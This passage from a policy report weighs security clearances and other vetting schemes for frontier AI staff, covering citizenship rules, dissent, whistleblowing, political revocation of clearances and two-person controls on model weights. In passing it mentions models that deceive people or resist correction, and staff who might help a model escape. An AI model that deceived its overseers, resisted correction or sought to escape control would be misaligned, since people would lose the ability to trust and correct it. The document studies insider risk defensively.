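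If researchers excluded by the rule took other jobs within the United States, the country would keep their talent, but their moves could undermine the rule. A researcher who left a frontier company for a 20-person startup would take the same knowledge to an employer with much weaker security. Lawmakers could extend the requirement to the startup, but that would exclude non-citizens from more of the industry and force more of them to go abroad.

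A clearance requirement would also hurt safety work, even if it were meant to make AI safer. LawAI counts hundreds of people at frontier companies who work on alignment, safety and security. Many of them have to examine unreleased models closely, so a broad rule would cover them, and the non-citizens among them would have to stop doing that work.

### The case for favoring citizens

The opposite view, that AI companies should favor US citizens, gained attention in October 2026 after the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room at the company. *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the room for highly confidential meetings. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, both expressed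 this view in response to the arrest.

This is a call to prefer citizens in hiring. It would leave those citizens unvetted, and a company that adopted it without a legal mandate could break federal discrimination law. But Luckey and Maguire think the industry can manage with fewer foreign workers, and a clearance requirement would test whether it can.

The best security argument for a citizens-only rule is that a foreign government can coerce its own citizens, because it has legal power over them and physical power over their families. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cite China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese citizens to help the state's intelligence work, as a reason to restrict Chinese access to US research. The argument is much stronger for Chinese citizens than for Canadian or British ones, but a citizens-only rule would exclude them all.

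A clearance requirement might also benefit American workers. Kraus, who wants more AI immigration, accepts that foreign researchers may compete with some Americans for jobs and that policymakers face a trade-off between leading the industry and giving native-born Americans a larger share of it. Companies forced to hire citizens might raise pay further or train more of them. That could work over a decade, but in the short run the supply is limited because citizens earn fewer than half of the relevant doctorates. Companies already offer some researchers pay packages of more than $100 million, which suggests that equally good people are hard to find.

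Kraus responds to concerns about espionage by arguing that only a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets, and that China is so close behind the United States that it would gain a limited amount from copying American methods.

### Defense firms, space firms and the national laboratories

SpaceX is probably the best example for people who think a company can lead the world without most foreign talent. Export rules treat rockets as military technology, so the company hires almost entirely "US persons," and it launches far more than any foreign competitor. Anduril works under similar rules.

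However, US persons include permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, whom a clearance requirement would exclude. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying and refusing to hire them, but it dropped the case in 2025. SpaceX therefore shows that a company can do well without visa holders, but not that it can do well with citizens alone. SpaceX also had less talent to lose, because American aerospace engineers have few foreign employers to choose from and the best rocket companies were already American. In AI, most leading researchers were educated abroad, and their home countries have companies that want to hire them.

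Just Security describes how chipmakers, aerospace companies and defense contractors have employed foreigners for decades under written plans that keep each person away from the technology they are not allowed to see. Most staff never need a license, and the firms concentrate their checks on the few jobs that involve controlled material. This approach is closer to the 50-custodian rule than to the 1,000-person one.

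The national laboratories combine the two approaches. Staff who design nuclear weapons need clearances, while foreign scientists do unclassified research at many of the same institutions. This arrangement has preserved the labs' access to foreign talent, but it has drawn criticism in the Senate. *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Chinese nationals made more than 5,000 visits to the labs in fiscal 2025. In a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, Senators Cotton and Lee called the numbers a "systemic exposure" to an adversary. They have introduced the GATE Act, which would limit access for people from hostile countries.

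A visit could last only an afternoon, and the number of visits doesn't show what anyone saw or took. But the letter is a reason to doubt that a narrow AI rule would stay narrow. A company with 50 cleared custodians and several hundred foreign researchers working nearby would face the same complaint from Congress that the labs do now, and one theft by a researcher without a clearance might be enough to get the rule extended to all of them.

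### If AI agents do more of the research

AI agents do a growing share of the research at frontier companies, which could reduce the talent lost to a clearance requirement. If agents write the code and run the experiments, fewer people need direct access to the weights. A company might then need only 50 people in jobs that once took several hundred, and find enough citizens to fill them. Foreign researchers could propose experiments from outside the restricted systems and see only the results. Companies would need to check those results for secrets, a precaution similar to RAND's proposal to limit how much data leaves the system that holds the weights.

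Agents would also let each remaining person do more. An engineer who directs a thousand agents with access to the training code has more power to steal or sabotage than any single engineer had in 2023. That strengthens the case for vetting the engineer thoroughly. It also makes rejecting a good engineer more harmful, because a less capable replacement's errors of judgment would spread through all the agents' work.

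Delays would also become more harmful. Several generations of AI models can appear in a year, so a researcher who spent nine months waiting for a clearance would return to different work. To use clearances in this field, a government would have to investigate people before their jobs existed, but its sponsorship rules do not allow this for companies without a classified contract.

A foreign competitor that hires the excluded researchers would also have its own AI agents. If those agents can already do most of the researchers' work, each hire would help the competitor less. But if the scarce skill is knowing which experiments are worth running, a few dozen experienced people could matter more than they do today, and some of them would be non-citizens the rule had excluded.

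## What would it cost in openness and internal dissent?

Staff who received clearances would keep their jobs, but some would lose part of their freedom to publish research or criticize their employers. The government could also end their work in the field by suspending their clearances. How much they lost would depend mostly on whether the government only vetted people or also classified their work.

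### What vetting restricts and what classification restricts

The restrictions on publishing come from access to classified information, not from the background check. Before seeing any classified information, clearance holders sign a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, which normally binds them for life. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must ask an official before disclosing it. Information can also stay classified after a leak, so a clearance holder may not be allowed to confirm something newspapers have already printed.

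People with access to compartmented intelligence sign a second agreement, which requires prepublication review. They must send the government any writing that touches on such intelligence, even a novel, before showing it to outsiders, and this duty continues after they leave their jobs. Reviewers are supposed to answer within 30 working days and can demand cuts.

The courts have enforced these agreements strictly. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not argue in court that the book contained secrets, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court made him hand over his profits. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge from five former government employees who considered the review system too vague and slow.

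Suppose an AI engineer gets a clearance only so that she can attend briefings about Chinese hackers. She could publish a paper on training methods without asking the government, though she might have to submit an article about Chinese espionage for government review. If Congress classified the model itself, as Arnold proposes, she would need government permission to publish almost anything specific about her own work, even years later as a university professor.

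### How much companies already keep secret

Frontier companies already withhold much of their technical work. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to give the model's size, hardware or training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Classifying training methods would therefore deprive outside researchers of much less information now than in 2020.

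Companies may also hold back work that makes them look bad. The American Bazaar relays a report that Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who left OpenAI in September 2025, complained in an internal message that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use. This is a secondhand account of one person's complaint, but it suggests a reluctance to publish that government secrecy could make worse.

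The larger loss would probably be in safety research. Companies still publish safety test results, methods for monitoring their models, and examples of models deceiving people or resisting correction. Outside researchers would want to know if a model kept its goals when people tried to change them, but under Arnold's proposal that finding could make the model a state secret.

Company secrecy is also easier to undo than classification. Executives can publish a result the day they decide to, and California law lets most employees take their general skills to a competitor. Officials who classify information usually set a release date, which can be 10 or even 25 years away, and by then most facts about a 2026 model would be of only historical interest.

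### How the government takes a clearance away

An agency that receives a worrying report can suspend someone's access at once and investigate afterward. The person's employer must then take them off classified work. Contractors can get a hearing, but a contested case can last most of a year. An engineer at a defense company might spend that time on an unclassified project. If a clearance requirement covered all frontier research, an AI company might have no comparable work to offer a suspended employee.

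Federal rules also require contractors to report adverse information about their cleared staff, though they are not supposed to pass on rumors. A manager who resented a critic could sideline her without firing her for dissent, by truthfully reporting that she had copied test results to a personal folder and leaving the government to suspend her clearance.

An employee challenging a clearance decision could expect little help from the courts. Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a naval refit facility in Washington State because the Navy denied him a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could review whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it was right to deny the clearance. The justices regarded a clearance decision as a prediction about someone's future behavior, which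 they thought security officials were better placed to make.

Presidents and agencies have since cited *Egan* as support for broad, even unchecked, power over secrets. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) objects that the case began as a question about what Congress intended, and that the Court strayed from it when it discussed presidential power. The Court left room for Congress to provide more review, so lawmakers writing an AI clearance law could let judges examine clearance decisions about AI staff if they said so clearly.

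Without such a provision, California's AI workers would face precedents like *Dorfmont v. Brown*, a 1990 case in the federal appeals court for the western states. Dorfmont sued to stop the government from revoking her clearance, arguing that a hearing examiner and an appeals board had denied her due process. The trial court dismissed the case because it had no power to review the revocation, and the appeals court agreed.

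Someone who alleges discrimination or punishment for speech may have a better chance. FAS's *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* calls the courts' power to hear such claims a recurring source of confusion. It describes a petition that asked the Supreme Court to settle the question in a case against the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but the Court declined to hear the case. In 2018 Gregory Katsas, an appeals judge in Washington, D.C., expressed skepticism about applying *Egan* to constitutional claims. The law remains unsettled, and an AI researcher who sued would be out of work while the courts considered the case.

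### Protection for whistleblowers

Federal law forbids officials from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure, and this also covers contractors' employees. They can report wrongdoing to supervisors, inspectors general and certain committees of Congress, but not to the press. Those who suffer retaliation can complain to an inspector general and then appeal to a panel of inspectors general. But the reviewers must defer heavily to the agency's view of the security threat, and the statute gives employees no right to take the dispute to court.

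California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some AI company staff a stronger remedy against their employers. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

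SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many engineers, although other California laws protect workers who report illegal conduct. SB 53 also does not protect anyone who takes their concerns to a reporter.

A clearance requirement would further weaken SB 53's protection for whistleblowers. Suppose a tester learns that her company hid evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Today she can take the evidence to the attorney general. If the government then suspended her clearance, SB 53 would not restore it, and the company could say that it removed her only because she no longer met a legal condition of the job. If the evidence itself were classified, giving it to the attorney general could be a crime.

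The official channels can also fail people who use them. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, helped Pentagon investigators examine a wasteful surveillance program in the early 2000s. He later spoke to a newspaper reporter but says he revealed no secrets. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act. They dropped all ten the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but by then he had lost his career.

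### Could the people who resigned in autumn 2026 have spoken as freely?

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after three years. About 100 million people saw his posts warning about AI, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave, and quotes him saying that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners." Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Digital Market Reports reported in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports at OpenAI, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken."

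All three could probably have made these general criticisms with a clearance, since no secrecy agreement forbids someone from saying that AI could kill everyone or that a company is reckless. But if the models had been classified, a former employee who backed up such a warning with an unpublished test result could have gone to prison.

Hubinger would have taken the greatest additional risk, because he criticized the company while working there. A clearance holder in his position would have to consider whether officials might see public criticism as poor judgment. They might never do so, but if they did, he would have little way to contest their decision.

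Frontier AI staff already have financial reasons not to dissent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Losing a clearance could affect a dissenter for longer, since it would count against them at every employer the requirement covered.

| What an employee wants to do | Company vetting only | Clearance required, model unclassified | Model classified |
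|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a paper on the model | Needs the company's approval | May also need government review if it draws on classified briefings | Needs government approval |
| Report a hidden danger to California's attorney general | SB 53 protects some safety staff | SB 53 still applies but cannot restore a clearance | Possibly a crime if the report includes classified details |
| Warn the public after resigning | Risks a lawsuit over trade secrets | Also risks future jobs that need a clearance | Risks prison for revealing classified details |

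Clearance rules would suppress some dissent that would have improved security. The people who told Reuters about OpenAI's shared code repository described a weakness that a spy could use. If that repository had held classified research, describing its weak controls to a reporter might have been a crime, and the company would have faced less public pressure to fix them.

### Political use of clearances

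J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, lost his clearance after a dispute over weapons policy. In 1949 a committee he chaired advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953 and listed his opposition to the bomb among the charges. At the 1954 hearing, the commission's lawyer used files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission also voted against restoring it, four to one, a day before it was due to expire.

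The case against Oppenheimer had a factual basis. He had had many Communist friends, and he admitted lying to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of the Soviets. The commissioners said they based their decision on his associations and character, not his advice about the bomb. But officials had known about most of this when they renewed his clearance in 1947, and they found it disqualifying only after he had made powerful enemies. In 2022 the energy secretary voided the decision, saying the process had broken the commission's own rules.

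In a more recent example, President Trump acted in April 2025 against Chris Krebs, the former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, who had refused to endorse Trump's false claim that Joe Biden stole the 2020 election. Trump also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs then worked, pending a review of whether they served the national interest. The White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* presents the action as a defense of free speech against officials who had censored it. In a second memorandum, Trump suspended the clearances of Miles Taylor, another former official who had criticized him, and of people at organizations the White House linked to Taylor, including the University of Pennsylvania.

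Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* quotes SentinelOne as saying that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it would cooperate with the review. Krebs resigned a week later. Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025) found that other cybersecurity companies mostly kept quiet.

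SentinelOne could keep operating without those clearances because most of its staff did not need them. But if an AI company needed clearances for 1,000 researchers, a president could stop its research by withdrawing the clearances in a one-page memorandum, without accusing any of the researchers of wrongdoing. Executives who knew this might avoid hiring prominent critics of the government and might discourage their own staff from speaking out.

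### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models shows how a policy disagreement can become one about trust. On February 27, a day after the company's chief executive publicly explained why it would not drop those limits, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called it a supply-chain risk. During the dispute, a Pentagon official cited Anthropic employees with ties to China.

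The complaint about staff deserves some weight, since China can pressure its citizens' families. But it does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic, when other frontier companies also employ many Chinese researchers. DCSA had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A facility clearance doesn't mean the government has investigated every researcher, but the judge found that the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk from the company before the dispute became public.

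On August 27 the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Officials had written their four-page justification one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The day after they made the designation formal, one of them emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The judge also cited a warning from 38 employees of major AI companies that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the risks of AI.

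On September 25, however, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain risk label that the Pentagon had placed on Anthropic under another law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI, and that the company had received a fair chance to respond.

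In both cases the judges could examine the government's reasons. If the Pentagon had instead suspended the clearances of Anthropic's researchers, *Egan* might have prevented the judges from doing so. The company could then have lost most of its workforce in a contract dispute without ever getting a ruling on whether the security concern was genuine.

### The fear that clearances would remove safety staff

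Some people in AI safety expect clearances to push out the staff most worried about the technology. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the fictional company OpenBrain signs a Pentagon contract that requires everyone working on its models to get a clearance within two months. Most employees get theirs in time. The company sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views, and "AI safety sympathizers," because it fears the last group might become whistleblowers. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, stays at the company and keeps passing secrets to Beijing.

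The scenario describes a feared outcome but is not evidence that it would happen. The adjudicative guidelines do not treat concern about AI safety as a reason to deny a clearance, and an applicant denied on that ground could contest the denial at a hearing. But nobody can apply without a sponsor, so a company could decline to sponsor its critics, who would then have no denial to appeal. A law could reduce this risk by making companies sponsor everyone whose current job requires a clearance.

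### Safety oversight behind closed doors

Defenders of secrecy can point to nuclear weapons work, where people with clearances oversee safety. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 as an independent check on the Energy Department's weapons sites. Its staff can inspect classified operations, and it publishes recommendations that the energy secretary must answer publicly. A similar board for AI could examine a secret model and tell the public that the model's safeguards were inadequate without explaining how to build the model.

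But this board came more than 40 years after the first bomb. In December 1949, operators at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine over nearby communities in an experiment. The public did not learn of it until 1986. An AI clearance law would need to set up independent inspectors at the start, because outsiders might not know enough to demand them later.

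Congress can also oversee secret work. Members have access to classified information because of the office they hold, and their staff can get clearances. But members may be unable to tell voters what they learn. Senator Ron Wyden knew from classified briefings that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but before Edward Snowden's leak in 2013 he could only hint at it. A senator who learned that an AI company was hiding a dangerous test result could also be limited to hints.

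Clearances could help some internal critics. A safety researcher who could read intelligence on Chinese AI would be better able to challenge an executive who claimed that any delay would let China win. But as with threat briefings, she could not share the evidence with colleagues who lacked clearances.

Much of this oversight would not require clearing a company's entire staff. As long as commercial models remain unclassified, inspectors with legal access can examine them without clearances. A few cleared inspectors could handle any related intelligence, and researchers would remain free to disagree publicly with the inspectors.

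## Which other vetting schemes could be used instead?

Nuclear power plants and disease laboratories already vet civilian staff whose work could endanger many people, usually without giving them an ordinary security clearance. Some of these schemes rely mainly on background checks, while others also include monitoring staff behavior after they start work. The rules for nuclear power plants are the best model for dealing with AI company employees whose loyalties change on the job, although there is little public evidence of how many saboteurs those rules have stopped.

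### Unescorted access at nuclear power plants

The company that runs a US nuclear power plant decides who may enter its protected areas without an escort, using standards set by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These standards, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, also cover anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, even from another site. An AI company could apply the same test to engineers who can change a training run from home.

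Before granting access, the company verifies the applicant's identity and checks their credit history, criminal record, references and last three years of employment. The applicant also takes a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews anyone whose scores suggest a problem, and everyone applying for the most critical jobs. Foreign nationals are eligible, but the company confirms their immigration status and tries to get financial records from the countries where they have lived.

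The company keeps monitoring people after it grants them access. Everyone with access takes a course on spotting worrying behavior, passes an exam and refreshes the training each year. They must report anything about a colleague that could threaten the plant. A reviewing official reassesses the colleague and, if there is reason to doubt them, withdraws their access during the investigation. Staff must also report their own arrests, and the official must review the case the same day. Supervisors assess each person every year and must interview anyone they don't see often enough to judge.

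The company repeats the credit and criminal checks at least every five years, and every three years for guards, reactor operators and people who administer the plant's computer networks. It also repeats the psychological assessment for these groups every five years. Managers must reapprove the access list for the most sensitive areas every 31 days, removing anyone whose job no longer requires entry. A similar monthly review would do more to limit access to OpenAI's shared code repository than any background check.

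People who lose access can learn the reasons, give their side and ask for an independent review inside the company, but they stay out in the meantime. Other plants can see the denial and can't let the person in, even with an escort, until the full vetting process is complete. A similar rule for a handful of AI companies would make it harder for a fired insider to move to a competitor. It could also make it harder for an innocent person to work elsewhere in the industry because of one official's mistake.

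AI companies could copy most of this vetting on their own. But they would need legal authority to check fingerprints with the FBI, and federal disability law limits psychological testing of employees. A regulation requiring both fingerprint checks and psychological testing would reduce their legal risk.

### The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program

The Human Reliability Program adds to a clearance instead of replacing it. It covers people who work with nuclear explosives or large quantities of weapons-usable material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* requires them to already hold the Department of Energy's "Q" clearance, which is roughly equivalent to Top Secret. A favorable clearance decision doesn't guarantee a place in the program, so the government does not regard a clearance alone as enough for someone with access to a nuclear weapon.

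A federal official recertifies each person every year after a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a check of their security file. The medical assessment includes an interview with a psychologist and, every third year, a written psychological test. Staff take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and some also take a polygraph. The program excludes anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years, a rule that would probably exclude more people at San Francisco AI companies than at a weapons plant.

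Supervisors must immediately remove anyone they reasonably believe to be unreliable. The removal is provisional and is not in itself a reason to stop the person's pay. The person must get written notice within five business days. If the department later revokes the certification, it must explain why and offer a review, and an under secretary can overturn the decision. For AI staff, a temporary, paid removal would be much less damaging than a suspended clearance that left them with no work to do.

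The program's list of warning signs would suit a research company less well. It includes deceit and recurring money trouble, but also hostility toward authority, moodiness and "any unusual conduct" that suggests someone is unreliable. A manager could apply several of these to a safety researcher who was depressed about AI and argued with executives.

### Pathogen laboratories in the United States and Canada

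The United States uses a much simpler check for people who handle anthrax, ricin and other dangerous pathogens and toxins. The FBI searches criminal, immigration, national security and other records to see whether the applicant falls into a category Congress has barred. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, excludes people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, unlawful drug users and people in the country illegally, among others. Foreign scientists can qualify, but citizens of countries the United States considers state sponsors of terrorism need green cards.

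The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the laboratories and grants access, reports that 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. Approval lasts three years. The FBI barred 18 people that year, seven of them for being in the country illegally and six for past convictions. It barred no one for links to terrorism or a foreign government. Four people appealed, and none succeeded.

Earlier results were similar. According to the Justice Department Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005), the FBI had approved 11,830 people by the end of 2004 and barred 72, or about 0.6 percent of those it decided on, only one of them as an agent of a foreign power. Of the 20 people who appealed, six won. The FBI usually finished within 45 days, far faster than a Top Secret investigation. The Pentagon wanted to exempt 400 people who already had clearances,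 but the law did not allow it. The report also found that the FBI searched some databases that a Top Secret investigation did not routinely cover at the time.

Fixed categories make the check quick and hard to manipulate, but they catch few of the people AI companies worry about. Linwei Ding, the engineer who stole Google's trade secrets, would probably have passed, since China is not on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. The check also ignores most behavior. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, mailed the anthrax that killed five people in 2001. Ivins, who died before prosecutors could charge him, had no disqualifying conviction, but he had emailed a colleague about his paranoid thoughts. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents must now also assess their staff's suitability.

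Canada gives a government minister more discretion. The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015) require a special clearance for certain pathogens and toxins. The minister consults criminal, police intelligence and credit records and an assessment by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. The minister also considers whether someone could induce the applicant to do harm, a concern similar to the worry about foreign governments threatening relatives. The criteria cover membership in terrorist, criminal and violent groups and association with people involved in them, but not peaceful beliefs.

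Foreign nationals can apply for Canada's biosecurity clearance if they supply a résumé, a visa if needed, and police records from each country where they have lived in the past five years. The minister must grant the clearance to anyone who doesn't pose an "undue risk," whereas US adjudicators resolve doubts against the applicant. The clearance lasts up to five years and, according to the Government of Canada's *Biosecurity* guide, remains valid when its holder changes employers. Applicants have 30 days to appeal a refusal. The guide gives no refusal figures, so the scheme's accuracy is hard to judge.

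People without a Canadian clearance can enter with an escort, who must stay in the same room and may supervise only one person at a time. This works for occasional visitors but would be expensive for an AI company whose foreign researchers needed the restricted systems every day.

### Technology control plans

In a July 2026 article for Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel recommend that AI companies adopt technology control plans so that foreign researchers can keep their jobs. Chipmakers and defense contractors use these plans to comply with the deemed-export rule on sharing controlled technology with foreign staff. A plan sets out who may see which technology and under what conditions, and covers training, physical security and regular self-evaluation.

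AI companies have an unusual problem because a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want companies to log what staff ask internal models and what the models answer. They would match the vetting to each person's access:

- Most staff would face only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists.
- Staff who query unreleased models, or test them for help with cyberattacks or weapons, would face a review of their foreign contacts, including regular travel and financial ties.
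- The few who could move weights or disable safeguards would face checks adapted from SEAD 4, the government's clearance criteria, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

The review of contacts comes from military export rules, which say that nationality alone doesn't bar someone from access. The review would still be hard to apply. A Chinese researcher who visits her parents every year travels regularly and stays in contact with Chinese nationals, and the company would have to decide whether that made her a risk. Since the United States refuses military technology licenses for Chinese nationals, Khawam and Schnabel would probably keep her out of some weapons tests but let her use the model for other research.

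California's law on background reports makes the deeper checks harder, because candidates can ask to see an outside investigator's report. Employers that do the checks themselves avoid some of these rules, but they generally have to share any public records they collect. The law relaxes the notice requirement when an employer already suspects misconduct, so it hinders routine screening more than investigations of a specific suspicion.

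Khawam and Schnabel propose getting around this law by having the government keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation. The pathogen schemes work in a similar way. A laboratory submits a person's details and learns whether that person may have access, while the government keeps the intelligence. For an AI company, an agency could search its own records and recommend full access, limited access or none.

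The company would find such a recommendation hard to reject, because it could not see the evidence and would take the blame for a later theft. In practice, the government would often make the decision. Employees would therefore need to be able to appeal to the agency that held the file, as in the pathogen schemes. An internal company review would not help much if the reviewers could not see the file either.

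### How the schemes compare

The table includes the SL5 Task Force's SenL tiers, under which companies vet their own staff. Its entry for the technology control plan describes Khawam and Schnabel's proposal.

| Scheme | Insiders it addresses | Non-citizens eligible? | Attention to behavior after hiring | Questions about belief | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full US clearance | People with foreign ties, debts, criminal records or false identities | Almost never | Record checks and a duty to report | Only about terrorism and political violence | High |
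| SenL vetting | Much the same, but without federal records | Yes, though foreign records are harder to check | Rescreening every 13 to 18 months, with more monitoring in higher tiers | None specified in the revised standard | Moderate to high |
| Nuclear power plant access | People who are dishonest, unstable or changing on the job | Yes | Trained coworkers and yearly supervisor reviews | None required | Moderate |
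| Human Reliability Program | The same, plus people impaired by drugs or illness | Almost never, because it requires a clearance | Yearly medical and psychological reviews, with immediate removal | Those in the clearance process | Very high |
| FBI pathogen check | People in barred legal categories | Yes, with exceptions | New records check every three years | None | Low |
| Canadian pathogen clearance | People with criminal or violent ties, or open to pressure | Yes, with extra documents | Suspension if new information arrives | About violent groups, not opinions | Moderate |
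| Technology control plan | Mainly foreign staff who might pass on technology | Yes, with some limits | Logs of model use, and continuous vetting for a few | None specified | Low for most staff, high for a few |

### Which scheme fits someone who changes on the job?

The nuclear plant rules fit best because they rely on observations by coworkers and supervisors, who are the most likely to notice when an engineer becomes attached to a model or starts talking about helping it escape. Blake Lemoine's managers, for example, knew early on about his attachment to Google's chatbot LaMDA. The Human Reliability Program involves even closer monitoring, but it would exclude nearly all foreign staff.

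Coworkers could also have helped in Ding's case. According to his indictment, another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance while he was in China, making it look as though he was at work. Training might have led that employee to refuse or report the request. But a friend willing to do that favor might also ignore the training, as some of Jack Teixeira's colleagues did when they kept their concerns about him to themselves.

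An AI version would need to define what behavior staff must report. Like a clearance question, the list should cover conduct, such as Paul's offer to help a model escape, and not opinions like those in Ellen's essays. It might also include hiding that a model failed a test, or repeatedly seeking access that the job doesn't require. Without that limit, staff would report eccentric opinions, which are common at these companies.

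Because betrayal is rare, most reports would be false alarms. The company should therefore start with something reversible, such as moving Paul to other work on full pay while it looks into his remark. It should also accept reports about executives, which the staff who run the program may be reluctant to pursue. Nuclear plants face audits of their access programs about every two years and answer to a regulator. A voluntary program at an AI company would have no audits or outside oversight unless the company arranged them.

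### Limiting what one person can do

Before officials add a job to the Human Reliability Program, they must look for tighter physical or administrative controls that would make the extra vetting unnecessary, and use them if practicable. An AI company could likewise remove an engineer's ability to copy weights before investigating the engineer's private life.

An NRC rule reproduced by FindLaw has a good test for the remaining jobs. It covers anyone who could steal nuclear material or commit sabotage alone, with help from someone who lacks special authorization, or by directing or coercing others. Applied to AI, the test would cover executives who can order a subordinate to move the model weights, even if their own accounts lack access to them. It should also cover engineers who can get AI agents to move them.

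A rough calculation shows how much these limits can achieve. Suppose a company has 20 custodians of its weights, each with an illustrative 1 percent chance of being willing to steal them, independently of the others. If any custodian can act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is about 18 percent. Vetting that halved each person's risk would cut this to just under 10 percent, and so would reducing the number of custodians to ten without vetting anyone. Requiring two custodians to act together would cut the chance to below 2 percent, even if dishonest custodians always found each other. Combining that rule with the vetting would cut it to about 0.4 percent.

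The two-person rule would be less effective if both custodians were loyal to the same model, or if the second person approved requests without reading them. An AI agent should not count as the second person if the first person controls it.

Vetting alone is not enough to protect nuclear plants from sabotage. In August 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor, which shut the reactor for months. Staff went through security checks, but investigators still suspected an insider. They never identified the culprit. In response, the operator added cameras and stopped people from entering some areas alone.

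An administrator who can approve both halves of a two-person request, or delete the log afterward, can defeat these controls. The nuclear plant rules require vetting for the people who grant access and for those who handle the background files. An AI company that can vet only a few people closely should include its access administrators, even if they know nothing about training models.
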